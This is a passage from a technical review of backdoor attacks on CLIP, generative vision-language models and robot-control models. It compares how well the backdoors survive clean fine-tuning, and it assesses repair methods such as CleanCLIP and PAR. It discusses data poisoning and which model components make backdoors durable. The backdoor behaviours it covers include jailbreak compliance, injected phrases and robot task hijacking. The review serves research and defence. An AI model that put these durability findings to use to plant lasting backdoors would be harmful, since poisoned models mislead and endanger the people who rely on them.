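| Version | Attacker needs | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadCLIP | data only | 98.81% | 92.50% |
| with the target blended into the original caption | data only | 63.22% | 51.37% |
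| plus a trigger closer to real pictures of the target | data only | 84.30% | 81.83% |
| plus tighter grouping of triggered pictures | data only | 91.82% | 89.61% |
| plus selected pairs | data only | 98.92% | 93.41% |
| plus the ALIGN penalty | control of training | 99.99% | 97.34% |
| plus the EWC penalty (full BadCLIP++) | control of training | 99.99% | 99.99% |

Without the two penalties, fine-tuning lowers the success rate of BadCLIP++ from 98.92% to 93.41%, almost the same as BadCLIP's 92.50%. The 93.41% figure is the relevant one for poisoned web data, because an attacker who can only supply data can't apply the penalties. The changes such an attacker can make left the captions less conspicuous but hardly made the backdoor more durable.

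A backdoor can survive fine-tuning even if the attacker doesn't control training. In this experiment, such a backdoor still worked on about 93% of triggered pictures after fine-tuning, which would be enough for most attackers. The near-perfect result required control of training, which reduced the share of triggered pictures on which the backdoor failed from 6.6% to 0.01%.

Selecting the pairs raised the success rate by 7.1 points before fine-tuning but only 3.8 points after it. The EWC penalty made no difference before fine-tuning but added 2.65 points afterwards. Besides protecting ordinary performance, the penalty may push the backdoor into parameters that clean training is unlikely to change much. Liang and colleagues tested it only in combination with all the other components, so its separate effect is unknown.

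The data-only rows also make the attacker look too strong in one respect, because the experimenters chose how long to train on the poisoned data and at what learning rate. Someone who only posts images online has to accept the victim's settings.

### Results from other groups

Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *InverTune*, and Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *GARD*, had no part in BadCLIP and measured the effect of ordinary fine-tuning while developing their own repair methods. Both groups also attacked OpenAI's CLIP, with mushrooms as the main target. They fine-tuned on 500,000 clean pairs, five times as many as Liang and colleagues used. All of the attacks started with success rates above 80%, and the table shows the rates after fine-tuning.

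| Attack | Liang, ResNet-50 | Sun, ResNet-50 | Wang, ResNet-50 | Wang, vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 64.5% | 33.7% | 35.6% | 44.1% |
| Blended | 57.9% | 64.1% | 0.2% | 75.7% |
| SIG | 80.4% | 55.6% | 5.7% | 22.8% |
| WaNet | 32.5% | 58.4% | not tested | not tested |
| BadEncoder | 53.2% | 19.7% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| BadCLIP | 92.5% | 86.0% | 89.7% | 89.6% |

The groups' results agree fairly well on BadCLIP but hardly at all on the simpler attacks, which evidently have no typical persistence. Liang and colleagues found that BadNets outlasted WaNet by a wide margin, while Sun and colleagues found the reverse. Wang and colleagues found that, with the same fine-tuning settings, the faint-overlay backdoor almost disappeared from one image encoder but kept three quarters of its success in another. The groups used different targets and drew some of the triggers differently,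 which may explain part of the disagreement.

Wang's BadCLIP result for ResNet-50 looks doubtful. After fine-tuning, the model's clean accuracy is 56.99%, identical to the vision transformer's, and its attack success rate is nearly the same. The other five ResNet-50 models all ended with clean accuracy between 54.5% and 54.9%, so someone may have copied the row by mistake. The vision transformer result is more reliable, and Sun and colleagues obtained a similar attack success rate of 91.6% with the same type of encoder.

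BadCLIP's persistence also varied across one laboratory's tests. When Sun and colleagues changed the target, the success rate after fine-tuning ranged from 79.7% for "ski" to 89.7% for "lemon". Changing the image encoder made a bigger difference. On a ResNet-101, fine-tuning lowered the success rate from 83.2% to 58.3%. BadCLIP is durable in most of these tests, but the success rate of about 90% after fine-tuning depends on the model.

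BadEncoder's attacker trains the image encoder directly, but Wang and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning almost eliminated the backdoor. The success rate of BadVision, another attack that requires control of training, fell from 99.6% to 38.1% on the vision transformer and from 84.7% to 11.5% on the ResNet-50. BadCLIP outlasted both with the ordinary training objective. Controlling training helps an attacker who uses it to make the backdoor last, but that control alone does not make a backdoor durable.

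All three groups had a reason to want ordinary fine-tuning to look weak. Liang and colleagues were presenting a durable attack, and the other two were presenting repair methods they hoped would do better. Their agreement on BadCLIP is still meaningful, because Sun's and Wang's groups had nothing to gain from making it look stronger than the other attacks. Neither group tested BadCLIP++, so the evidence for its near-perfect persistence comes from its own developers. Li and colleagues did reproduce BadCLIP++ for *TraceGuard*, but they used it to test data filters.

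### How much clean training

Wang and colleagues also repeated the fine-tuning with 20,000 ImageNet pictures, 20 from each category, instead of 500,000 captioned pictures. Each caption was "a photo of a" followed by the category name. The table shows the success rates that remained in the vision transformer.

| Attack | 500,000 captioned pictures | 20,000 ImageNet pictures |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 44.09% | 99.73% |
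| Blended | 75.71% | 90.11% |
| SIG | 22.81% | 93.22% |
| BadEncoder | 0.12% | 5.01% |
| BadCLIP | 89.61% | 99.91% |
| BadVision | 38.14% | 82.89% |

With the smaller dataset, even the plain patch survived almost intact. Wang and colleagues conclude that ordinary fine-tuning needs a large clean dataset to work. They may be right, but the smaller dataset also had far more uniform captions, and 10 rounds on it took about 3,100 steps instead of 78,000. Matching the number of steps would have taken about 250 rounds. The backdoors may have survived because the model saw too few different pictures, or because training stopped too early.

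In a separate test, *GARD* trained the BadVision model with the same ordinary loss on 20,000 ImageNet pictures, and 73.87% of the attacks still succeeded. Apparently the same procedure gave 82.89% in the table. This suggests that results can vary by about nine points between runs, so differences of a few points between simple attacks deserve little weight.

In the same test, fine-tuning raised the BadCLIP model's clean accuracy on ImageNet from 60.58% to 62.66%, presumably because it trained the model on the categories used in the evaluation. The attack success rate stayed at 99.90%, so a developer who adapted the model this way would see better accuracy on their task without having weakened the backdoor.

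A larger gap in the evidence is that Liang's and Wang's groups both fine-tuned at a learning rate of 0.0000045, and neither varied the rate or the number of rounds while keeping the data the same. Their results therefore can't show whether BadCLIP would survive a higher rate or a much longer run. Comparing results between groups gives only a weak hint of gradual forgetting. The plain patch's success rate was 99.7% after about 3,100 steps, 64.5% after 15,600 and 36% to 44% after 78,000, but the first of these runs used different data, and the faint overlay shows no such regular decline.

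### The poisoning rate

There is also little evidence on how the poisoning rate affects persistence. In 2023, Bansal and colleagues trained three models from scratch, each on 3 million image-text pairs, of which 75, 300 or 1,500 were poisoned. They then fine-tuned the image encoders on 50,000 labelled ImageNet pictures, and the backdoor disappeared from all three. Because this fine-tuning was supervised, it doesn't show what ordinary contrastive fine-tuning would have done. The models were also much weaker than OpenAI's CLIP, and the trigger was a plain patch.

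More recently, Liang and colleagues also tested BadCLIP++ as a watermark, a hidden mark that owners could use to recognise copies of their model. The table shows how often they could detect the mark in triggered pictures when they allowed one false alarm in 10,000.

| Poisoning rate | Detected before fine-tuning | Detected after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 90.31% | 82.31% |
| 0.3% | 98.54% | 97.12% |
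| 0.5% | 99.47% | 98.04% |
| 1.0% | 99.95% | 99.88% |

At the lowest rate, the mark started out weaker and lost eight points, compared with at most 1.4 at the higher rates. The results table attributes the last column to CleanCLIP, the modified fine-tuning method, but the description of the experiment mentions only fine-tuning on clean data. The test measures whether a picture's vector matches the mark, not whether the model calls the picture a banana.

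These models had the benefit of both training penalties, and even the lowest poisoning rate, 0.2%, was 20 times the 0.01% that was enough in the original attack on CLIP. An attacker who could poison only a small fraction of a web crawl might therefore get a less durable backdoor than the headline results suggest.

### The same encoder with a new classifier

Many developers use only CLIP's image encoder. They keep it frozen and train a single new layer, called a linear classifier, to sort its vectors into their own categories. In Liang and colleagues' ImageNet test of such classifiers, BadCLIP++ kept 87.43%, BadCLIP kept 76.00%, and BadNets fell to 0.19%. SIG, which had kept 90% of its success through full fine-tuning, fell to zero.

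The frozen encoder responds to the trigger as before, but the two classifiers use its output differently. Zero-shot classification compares that output with caption vectors, and the poisoned training taught the encoder to match the banana caption's vector when the trigger is present. The new classifier learns from the vectors of real pictures instead.

An invented example shows how the two can disagree. Suppose each vector has three numbers, for dog features, banana features and a feature that ordinary pictures never have. The dog caption's vector is (1, 0, 0) and the banana caption's is (0, 0.8, 0.6). The new classifier scores dogs by the first number and bananas by the second. It gives no weight to the third, which was zero in all its training pictures.

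| Picture of a dog | Vector | Zero-shot scores | New classifier's scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| with a plain patch | (0.4, 0, 0.92) | dog 0.40, banana 0.55 | dog 0.40, banana 0 |
| with a tuned trigger | (0.4, 0.8, 0.45) | dog 0.40, banana 0.91 | dog 0.40, banana 0.80 |

The plain patch works in zero-shot classification because it produces the third feature, which also appears in the banana caption. The new classifier doesn't use that feature, so it correctly labels the image a dog. The tuned trigger also produces features of real bananas, so both methods label the image a banana.

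A linear classifier can assign triggered pictures to the target even if their vectors differ from those of the target's real pictures, because the target's score only has to be the highest. When Sun and colleagues plotted the vectors from a BadCLIP model, the triggered pictures formed a separate cluster from the target's real pictures. Such plots reduce hundreds of dimensions to two, so the distances in them are only a rough guide.

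A plain patch that looks harmless on ImageNet can still cause errors on other tasks. Liang and colleagues trained another linear classifier on the BadNets encoder to read house numbers, a task with no banana category. The classifier read 59.15% of ordinary pictures correctly. When they added the trigger, it got 86.92% wrong and gave the same digit for 61.55% of the pictures. The attacker couldn't have chosen that digit in advance but could still disrupt the system. Liang and colleagues don't report how the same patch affects a clean encoder, so the backdoor may not have caused all of the errors.

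Their results on pet breeds are less informative. The pet collection has no bananas either, so they counted predictions in a related category, apparently dogs, as successes. Success rates ranged from 55% to 73%, but even the attack by Yang and colleagues, which had reached only 2.86% in zero-shot classification, scored 68%. About two thirds of the breeds in the collection are dogs, so a model without a backdoor could score as high.

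A backdoor can survive a new classifier even if the attacker doesn't control training. When Liang and colleagues reused their poisoned pairs on other models, they left out the two special penalties and measured success with linear classifiers. On CLIP with a vision transformer, BadCLIP++ succeeded 98.74% of the time, BadCLIP 89.26% and BadNets 0.05%. BadNets, which uses a plain patch, did better on three models of different design, succeeding 31% to 51% of the time on ALBEF, FLAVA and UniCL. So training a new classifier doesn't reliably disable even a simple trigger.

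Supervised fine-tuning may have worked for Bansal and colleagues for a similar reason. If they tested the model with a new classifier instead of the captions, as is usual, the trigger could have stopped working even if the encoder still responded to it.

After full fine-tuning, how often a backdoor works also depends on the task. Wang and colleagues tested their fine-tuned vision transformers on image-text retrieval, in which the model searches a collection for the text that best fits a picture, or the reverse. The plain patch still worked in 44.09% of classifications but only 1.76% of retrieval tests, although it was already weaker at retrieval before fine-tuning, at 53.38%. BadVision worked more often in retrieval (52.28%) than in classification (38.14%), and BadCLIP reached 99.58% in retrieval. Sun and colleagues counted a retrieval attack as successful if a text about the target appeared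 among the top ten results. By that more lenient measure, all six of their attacks survived fine-tuning slightly better in retrieval than in classification.

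## How long backdoors last in models that answer questions or control robots

How long a backdoor lasts in a generative vision-language model depends partly on which components contain it. Developers who adapt such a model often retrain the language model and the projector but leave the image encoder unchanged. Researchers have also measured how clean fine-tuning affects backdoors in robot-control models, which have the same three components plus others that produce movements.

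### Which components can hold a backdoor

*BackdoorVLM* (2025), a benchmark of backdoor attacks, covers five harmful behaviours in two open models, LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL. In one experiment, the researchers trained different components of LLaVA on data with a 5% poisoning rate, using a small patch as the trigger. The table shows the attack success rates.

| Behaviour | What the model does when the trigger is present | Encoder trained | Language model and projector trained | All three trained |
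|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted refusal | gives a fixed refusal instead of an answer | 99.8% | 99.3% | 99.9% |
| Malicious injection | answers normally, then adds the attacker's phrase | 86.8% | 95.5% | 100.0% |
| Jailbreak | complies with a harmful request | 97.1% | 97.1% | 99.7% |
| Concept substitution | calls a car a banana | 41.4% | 64.8% | 77.1% |
| Perceptual hijack | describes the *Mona Lisa* instead of the actual picture | 85.6% | 59.5% | 98.4% |

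A backdoor could form in the encoder alone, or in the other two components without the encoder. Backdoors in the encoder were better at making the model describe a different picture, while those in the language model were better at swapping one word for another.

An attacker who can only poison the training data cannot choose which part of the model holds the backdoor, because the victim decides which parts to train. If the victim freezes the encoder, the backdoor forms in the language model and the projector, which the next user is also likely to retrain. An attacker who controls training can put the backdoor in the encoder, where the next user's fine-tuning may never change it. This should make the backdoor more durable, but *BackdoorVLM* measures only how well backdoors form and does not test how well they survive later training.

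### Triggers in images and in text

The benchmark also compares trigger types at a poisoning rate of about 1%, with 200 poisoned examples added to 20,000 clean ones. In these tests, the researchers trained the language model and projector but kept the encoder frozen. One attack is a simplified version of ImgTrojan (2024), which uses an entire picture as its trigger.

| Trigger | LLaVA, refusal | LLaVA, hijack | Qwen, refusal | Qwen, hijack |
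|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word in the question | 100.0% | 98.4% | 99.9% | 99.0% |
| Small patch | 0.0% | 0.6% | 5.2% | 3.0% |
| Faint overlay | 97.3% | 93.8% | 64.3% | 72.2% |
| Entire picture (ImgTrojan) | 99.9% | 98.9% | 94.9% | 79.1% |

*BackdoorVLM* concludes that text triggers are far more reliable than image triggers. This holds for the patch at this poisoning rate, but with 1,000 poisoned examples it reached 99.0% for refusal and 65.4% for perceptual hijack on LLaVA. The patch evidently needs more poisoned examples than a word trigger does, and large image triggers need fewer than small ones.

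The patch's jailbreak results need to be compared with how often the model complied before poisoning. At the 1% poisoning rate, LLaVA complied with 32.3% of harmful requests when the patch was present. The original model had complied with 35.6%, so there is no sign of a working backdoor.

When poisoned examples carried both a text trigger and an image trigger, the models learned mainly the text. In the VL-Trojan attack on LLaVA, the text half of the trigger alone produced a refusal 100% of the time, and the image half alone never did. The researchers then added training examples that paired only one half of the trigger with normal answers. After that, the text half alone worked 9.3% of the time, while both halves together still worked 98.8% of the time. A model can therefore learn not to react to part of a trigger if its training data pairs that part with correct answers, but clean fine-tuning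 data contains no such examples.

### Test pictures unlike the training pictures

An attacker who publishes a fine-tuning dataset doesn't know what kinds of pictures users will later give the model. Liang, Liang and colleagues tested whether triggers still work when those pictures differ from the training pictures (*Revisiting Backdoor Attacks against Large Vision-Language Models from Domain Shift*, 2025). They used an image generator to restyle the training pictures as expressionist paintings or in a realistic style, and poisoned 5% of the examples. They then trained OpenFlamingo, an open generative model, on this data and tested it on ordinary photographs from COCO, a standard collection.

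| Trigger | Success after expressionist training pictures | Success after realistic training pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Plain patch | 7.7% | 14.3% |
| Faint overlay | 99.2% | 98.4% |
| Low-frequency pattern | 51.5% | 1.0% |
| Slight warping | 0.8% | 0.9% |
| Trigger tuned on the model (DualKey) | 97.4% | 39.9% |

Several attacks worked less well with the realistic pictures than with the expressionist ones, although realistic pictures would presumably look more like photographs. The researchers measured a larger change in the match between pictures and text in the realistic set.

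The plain patch did poorly only when every training picture had the new style. Its success rate stayed high when up to 90% of the pictures were restyled. A few original pictures were apparently enough for the model to learn that the patch mattered whatever the style.

These results come from changing the pictures, but persistence is about whether a backdoor survives changes to the model. In the earlier two-parameter example, a patched dog's banana score is *b·z*, where *b* is the model's reliance on patch-like features and *z* is their strength. An unfamiliar style might lower *z* from 1 to 0.2 while *b* stays at 1. Clean fine-tuning might instead lower *b* to 0.2 while *z* stays at 1. The score is 0.2 in both cases, but only fine-tuning has weakened the backdoor in the model. In the first case *b* is unchanged, so the backdoor would work again if the user went back to pictures in the old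 style.

A trigger that works across styles may still be easy to remove with clean fine-tuning. The faint overlay succeeded at least 98% of the time in this test, but in the CLIP experiments its success rate after clean fine-tuning ranged from 0.2% to 75.7%.

Liang, Liang and colleagues also designed an attack, MABA, that puts a conspicuous trigger over the parts of a picture most relevant to the model's answer. It kept about 80% of its original success on OpenFlamingo and a related model, Otter, but only 21% to 26% on BLIP-2. They suggest that BLIP-2 is more robust because fine-tuning changes fewer of its parameters. They report an improvement of 36.4 percentage points over the plain patch, but their individual results average about 34.5 points.

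In a larger test with 350,000 training examples from mixed sources, the reported success rates were as high as 97% at a poisoning rate of 0.2%. That is still 700 poisoned examples, more than three times as many as in the 1% experiments of *BackdoorVLM*. The models and attacks differ, but the comparison fits the pattern seen in CLIP, where the number of poisoned pairs mattered more than their share of the training data.

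### Robot models after clean fine-tuning

Vision-language-action models learn to control robots from demonstrations, which are recordings of a robot doing a task correctly. Users often fine-tune a released base model on demonstrations from their own robots, so a backdoor in the base model helps an attacker only if it survives fine-tuning.

In the INFUSE attack, Zhou and colleagues store a backdoor in the base model's more stable components before the model's release. The trigger is an ordinary object, such as a blue mug, and the poisoned demonstrations show the robot doing something other than the instructed task.

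For most simulated tests, the researchers planted the backdoor using LIBERO-90, a set of simulated tasks, and then fine-tuned the model on clean demonstrations from four other LIBERO task sets. They fine-tuned SpatialVLA on Bridge, a different collection of robot data, and tested it in another simulator, SimplerEnv. They compared INFUSE with BadVLA, a 2025 attack that assumes the attacker can also influence the user's fine-tuning. The table shows attack success rates after clean fine-tuning.

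| Model | Test | INFUSE | BadVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-7B | LIBERO | 95.3% | 31.7% |
| π0.5 | LIBERO | 85.9% | 45.2% |
| SpatialVLA-4B | SimplerEnv | 91.7% | 39.4% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | real robot arm | 79.8% | 36.6% |

All the figures, including BadVLA's, come from INFUSE's developers, who tested BadVLA without the influence over fine-tuning it was designed to have. BadVLA also did better in some tests than its averages suggest. On one LIBERO task set with π0.5, its success rate was 72.5%, about ten points below INFUSE's.

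### What counts as a successful attack on a robot

The percentages above measure how much the trigger disrupts the instructed task. They don't show how often the robot carried out the attacker's movements. Zhou and colleagues use a formula that they took from BadVLA:

$$
\mathrm{ASR}=\min\left(1,\ \left(1-\frac{A_{\mathrm{trig}}}{N_{\mathrm{trig}}}\right)\frac{A_{\mathrm{plain}}}{N_{\mathrm{plain}}}\right)
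$$

Here *A* is the share of instructed tasks that the attacked model completes, and *N* is the same share for a normal model. The subscripts show whether the trigger is present. The expression in parentheses is high if the trigger makes the model fail, and the last fraction lowers the result if the model also performs badly without the trigger.

In simulated LIBERO tests on handling different objects, INFUSE's version of OpenVLA completed 98.0% of tasks without the trigger and none with it.

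The real robot was much less reliable, even without an attack. When told to put an object in a box, the normal model and the INFUSE model without the trigger both succeeded 18% of the time. With the trigger, the INFUSE model succeeded 2% of the time. The formula gives an attack success rate of 88.9%, even though the robot failed 82% of the time without the trigger. Three of the four SimplerEnv tasks have the same problem, with normal success rates between 17% and 29%.

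The formula can also give a positive attack success rate when the trigger does nothing. In one of the comparisons, the attacked model completed 76.0% of tasks without the trigger and 77.5% with it. Its attack success rate was 15.3% because the formula compares the triggered result with the 96.6% completed by a normal model. The same problem inflates some of BadVLA's results. On another LIBERO task set, the trigger lowered BadVLA's task success only from 75.5% to 67.8%, but the formula gives an attack success rate of 22.9%. BadVLA may therefore have retained even less of its effect than the averages suggest.

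INFUSE's high attack success rates can also hide some forgetting of the backdoor, because even a modest deviation from the normal path can make a robot fail its task. Zhou and colleagues plotted the path of the robot's gripper with the trigger present, before and after clean fine-tuning. Fine-tuning had moved the path partly back towards normal, although it still differed noticeably.

### Storing the same backdoor in different components

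Zhou and colleagues planted the backdoor in different parts of OpenVLA and then fine-tuned each version on clean data. This experiment tests INFUSE's choice of components better than the comparison with BadVLA does.

| Components that received the backdoor | Average attack success after clean fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Image encoder, projector and language model | 95.3% |
| All components | 42.2% |
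| Only those that fine-tuning changes most | 10.8% |

The gap between 95.3% and 42.2% is good evidence that freezing the less stable components helps the backdoor last. When all the components learn the backdoor together, part of it probably depends on the action head, which produces the robot's movements. The user's fine-tuning then changes the action head and breaks that part of the backdoor.

The 10.8% figure is harder to interpret because the table gives only the rates after fine-tuning, which don't show whether the action head forgot the backdoor or never learned it properly. It may never have learned it properly because it receives the camera picture only after the frozen language model has processed it, and that model may have passed on little information about the trigger.

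An attacker who only supplies demonstrations can't freeze any part of the model, so the 42.2% result is more relevant to that attacker than INFUSE's 95.3%. A plain patch attack, which needs only altered training data, averaged just 7.8% after clean fine-tuning. The evidence that data-only backdoors last is therefore much weaker for robot models than for CLIP, where BadCLIP kept more than 90% of its success without any control of training.

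### A backdoor from five poisoned demonstrations

Disrupting a robot's task is much easier than making it complete a different one. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) attempted the latter in *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*. When the trigger object was present, the robot had to pick it up and place it in a spot the attacker had chosen, even though the instruction still named the original task. They counted an attack as successful only if the object ended up stable in that spot.

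In the main test on OpenVLA-OFT, the attacker replaced five of 500 demonstrations (1%) with poisoned ones. The attacker also controls how the model learns from the data, so this is not a data-only attack despite the low poisoning rate. The attacker first uses the model to adjust the trigger object's appearance, size and position. The attacker then trains separate add-on modules for clean and poisoned demonstrations, limits the conflict between them, and merges both into the model.

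Controlling the training substantially raised the attack's success rate. With the full method, the robot completed the attacker's task 86.4% of the time, compared with 68.8% when a single module was trained on all the demonstrations with the same adjusted trigger. Two earlier attacks with ordinary triggers and mixed training reached 7.6% and 14.8%. An attacker who can only supply data but has access to a copy of the victim's model might come close to the 68.8% result, but the researchers tested persistence only for the full method.

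They fine-tuned the attacked model on clean data for 1,000 or 5,000 steps and ran 500 attempts with the trigger and 500 without it. The last column below is a simple calculation of how often the model would succeed at the attacker's task if it lost general skill but kept the backdoor intact. It assumes that this success rate falls in the same proportion as success on ordinary tasks.

| Clean fine-tuning steps | Ordinary task success | Attacker's task success | Expected from loss of general skill alone |
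|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.2% | 86.4% | 86.4% |
| 1,000 | 94.6% | 77.4% | 85.9% |
| 5,000 | 90.2% | 73.4% | 81.9% |

Huang, Chen and colleagues acknowledge that part of the decline in the attacker's success probably comes from the robot handling objects worse in general. The calculation gives a rough idea of how much. After 1,000 steps, the robot had lost almost no ordinary skill, but the attacker's success was 8.5 points lower than expected. The gap was the same after 5,000 steps, which suggests that the backdoor weakened early and that most of the later decline reflects the loss of general skill.

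Chance could also explain the fall from 77.4% to 73.4%, since each figure comes from only 500 attempts, but it is unlikely to explain the initial nine-point fall. However, the attacker's task may be more fragile than the ordinary ones. If so, a small loss of skill would affect it more than the others, and the calculation would overstate forgetting.

Another of the researchers' tests shows why a lower success rate doesn't prove that a model has forgotten its backdoor. They slightly blurred the camera pictures without changing the model, so it can't have forgotten anything. Even so, ordinary task success fell to 91.0% and the attacker's success rate to 72.6%, almost the same as after 5,000 steps of clean fine-tuning.

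A more direct test would count how often the robot still fails its instructed task when the trigger appears. Before clean fine-tuning, it failed that task in 96.2% of triggered attempts but completed the attacker's task in only 86.4%, so in roughly one attempt in ten it did neither. If this share grew after fine-tuning, the robot would still be reacting to the trigger but carrying out the attack less skilfully. The persistence results include only completed attacks, so they can't distinguish a less skilful attack from a forgotten backdoor.

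Even 5,000 steps of clean fine-tuning is fairly short compared with the 20,000 steps the researchers used to plant the backdoor and the 50,000 they used to train each of the earlier attacks for comparison. They describe the clean fine-tuning as recovery of the attacked model, which had already learned these tasks. A user who adapts the model to a new robot may train for longer and on less familiar data, which could change the model more.

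The results aren't directly comparable with INFUSE's 95.3%, because INFUSE only has to disrupt the instructed task. Huang, Chen and colleagues also tested their attack on a real robot, where it completed the attacker's task in 46 of 80 attempts and disrupted the instructed task in 72. They planted that backdoor with two poisoned demonstrations per task and did not fine-tune the model on clean data afterwards.

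They suggest that the backdoor lasts because merging the modules spreads it through parameters that normal behaviour also uses. This is plausible, but they did not compare how long the backdoor lasts in merged and unmerged models. Their measurements therefore don't support this explanation, though they do support the claim that most of the attack survives 5,000 clean steps on one model and one task set.

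### Durability claimed without a fine-tuning test

Chen and colleagues did not test whether ATAAT's backdoor survives clean fine-tuning. Their argument about inactive neurons covers only the version where the attacker can modify the model's parameters. The data-only version adds a faint disturbance to the training images, along with a visible trigger, so that learning the backdoor conflicts less with learning the ordinary task. At a poisoning rate of 5%, or one to three demonstrations per task, it made OpenVLA carry out the attacker's action 83.5% of the time on one LIBERO task set, compared with 72.5% for the version with access to the model. The data-only attack started out stronger, but the researchers give no evidence of how long it lasts.

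Chen and colleagues attribute the failure of earlier data-only attacks to a conflict between clean and backdoor training. In their tests, an ordinary patch attack at the 5% poisoning rate left the model able to complete only 4.5% of its normal tasks. Backdoor attacks evidently don't always do this much damage. In experiments by Huang, Chen and colleagues, the two earlier attacks with mixed training left OpenVLA-OFT able to complete 86.2% and 91.6% of normal tasks on the same task set, though at a poisoning rate of 1%.

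The clean and backdoor gradients also conflicted less there, with an average cosine of −0.10 under ordinary mixed training, compared with about −0.4 in ATAAT's test of BadVLA. Both figures come from models still training on poisoned demonstrations, not from later clean fine-tuning.

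## Repair methods that go beyond clean fine-tuning

Ordinary clean fine-tuning can leave a backdoor in place because its loss is the same whether or not the model responds to the trigger. Repair methods try to change that response. Some add a term to the loss or reconstruct the trigger first, while others edit the parameters directly or intervene at inference. They also differ in how much clean data they need and whether they require a copy of the model from before the attack.

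### Matching each picture with an altered copy

CleanCLIP, which Bansal and colleagues published in 2023, adds a second task to contrastive training. Software makes an altered copy of every clean picture, for example by rotating it or changing its colours, and of every caption, by replacing or deleting words. The image encoder has to give a picture and its copy similar vectors, and the text encoder has to do the same for captions:

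$$
\mathcal{L}_{SS}=-\frac{1}{2N}\left(\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(\langle I_j,\tilde I_j\rangle/\tau)}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}\exp(\langle I_j,\tilde I_k\rangle/\tau)}+\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(\langle T_j,\tilde T_j\rangle/\tau)}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}\exp(\langle T_j,\tilde T_k\rangle/\tau)}\right)
$$

$$
\mathcal{L}_{CleanCLIP}=\lambda_1\,\mathcal{L}_{CLIP}+\lambda_2\,\mathcal{L}_{SS}
$$

The tildes mark the vectors of the altered copies, and the two λ weights balance the tasks. The new term never compares a picture with a caption. A backdoor links a visual pattern to a caption, so Bansal and colleagues reason that learning pictures and text separately should weaken the link.

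This can't be the whole explanation, because the clean pictures still don't contain the trigger. In the two-parameter example, the model's reliance on the patch, *b*, shrinks only if some training pictures have patch-like features. The alterations may supply those features. If a distortion looks a little like the trigger, the encoder has to learn that it doesn't change what the picture shows. Without such a distortion, training does little to reduce *b*.

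Bansal and colleagues tested the method on models they had trained from scratch with 1,500 poisoned pairs among 3 million. The table shows attack success rates after fine-tuning on 100,000 clean pairs.

| Attack | Before | Ordinary loss | New term only | CleanCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain patch | 99.94% | 99.8% | 0.9% | 10.46% |
| Faint overlay | 99.45% | 99.0% | 0.5% | 9.8% |
| Slight warping | 99.17% | 98.0% | 0.02% | 0.1% |
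| Patch, clean-label | 83.58% | 70.12% | 0.9% | 11.08% |

Used alone, the new term removes the backdoor almost completely, but the match between pictures and captions decays. Clean accuracy fell from about 19% to between 11% and 13%. With both terms, clean accuracy stayed above 18%.

The repair was less complete on a stronger model, OpenAI's CLIP. Using 250,000 clean pairs, CleanCLIP lowered the patch's success rate from 94.6% to 17%, and clean accuracy fell from 58.4% to 57%. The results also depended on the choice of clean data. On the models trained from scratch, the patch's success rate was 29.3% after repair with captions from COCO, but 2.5% after repair with the same number from the SBU Captions dataset. With 10,000 pairs instead of 100,000, the patch still worked 53% of the time, although the smaller set presumably also meant fewer training steps.

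The combined loss did not prevent backdoors from forming when Bansal and colleagues used it to train on the poisoned data. Three of the four attacks still succeeded at least 88% of the time, probably because the poisoned pairs kept reinforcing the link.

### Stripes, triangles and text

Singh, Croce and Hein (2024) suspected in *Perturb and Recover* that CleanCLIP did well in tests because its distortions happened to resemble the triggers, many of which were random noise. They replaced the noise with coloured stripes, faint triangles or a word that looks like a watermark. Their attacker controls only the data, and most of the attacks need no access to the model. They trained OpenAI's CLIP on 400,000 image-text pairs, 0.5% of them poisoned, and then repaired it with 250,000 clean pairs.

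Tests with a striped trigger support their suspicion. A faint striped overlay still worked 61.8% of the time after CleanCLIP. When Singh and colleagues added stripes to CleanCLIP's own distortions, that rate fell to 0.1%, but the success rate of the watermark text fell only from 42.4% to 34.6%. A defender would therefore have to guess the type of trigger in advance.

Giving the new term up to 1,000 times its normal weight did not help against a striped patch. Raising the learning rate from 0.00001 to 0.00003 cut the patch's success rate from 89.1% to 16.8%, but clean accuracy also fell, from 55.5% to 49.8%. Singh and colleagues conclude that CleanCLIP removes backdoors by damaging the poisoned model and not through its added term. This seems right for triggers unlike any of the distortions, but it is too general, because the term made a large difference to the noise triggers in the original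 tests.

Their own method, PAR, moves the model away from its poisoned state without assuming anything about the trigger. For each batch of clean pairs, it measures how far the vectors have moved:

$$
S_I = 2-\frac{2}{|B|}\sum_{n\in B}\cos\left(I_n,\,I_n^{\,pois}\right)
$$

Here *B* is the batch, *I* is a picture's current vector and *I*^pois is its vector in the poisoned model. *S*_T is the same quantity for captions. The full loss subtracts this movement from the ordinary contrastive loss until it passes a threshold *t*:

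$$
\mathcal{L}_{PAR}=\mathcal{L}_{CLIP}-\tfrac12\left(\mathbb{1}[S_I\le t]\,S_I+\mathbb{1}[S_T\le t]\,S_T\right)
$$

The symbol 𝟙 equals 1 while the condition in brackets is true and 0 afterwards. Early in training, moving the vectors away from their old values lowers the loss, so the encoders change quickly and the match between pictures and captions gets worse. Once the movement exceeds *t*, only the ordinary loss remains, and the model recovers. Singh and colleagues set *t* to 2.15, which corresponds to an average cosine of about −0.08 between the new and old vectors, or slightly more than perpendicular.

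Moving the vectors does not guarantee that the backdoor is gone. If training applied the same 95-degree rotation to every image and text vector, it would meet PAR's threshold but leave all similarities between pictures and captions unchanged, including the one between a dog picture with the trigger and "a photo of a banana". Singh and colleagues assume that a large enough change destroys the link between trigger and caption, so the evidence for PAR comes from their measurements. The table shows success rates after repair for two image encoders.

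| Trigger | ResNet-50, CleanCLIP | ResNet-50, PAR | ViT-B/32, CleanCLIP | ViT-B/32, PAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise patch | 14.5% | 6.3% | 6.4% | 0.1% |
| Striped patch | 62.3% | 42.4% | 86.8% | 50.1% |
| Faint noise | 19.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Faint stripes | 61.8% | 0.1% | 15.2% | 0.1% |
| Faint triangles | 48.7% | 10.3% | 91.4% | 15.9% |
| Watermark text | 42.4% | 18.1% | 62.9% | 37.3% |
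| BadCLIP | 40.1% | 30.4% | 19.6% | 18.2% |

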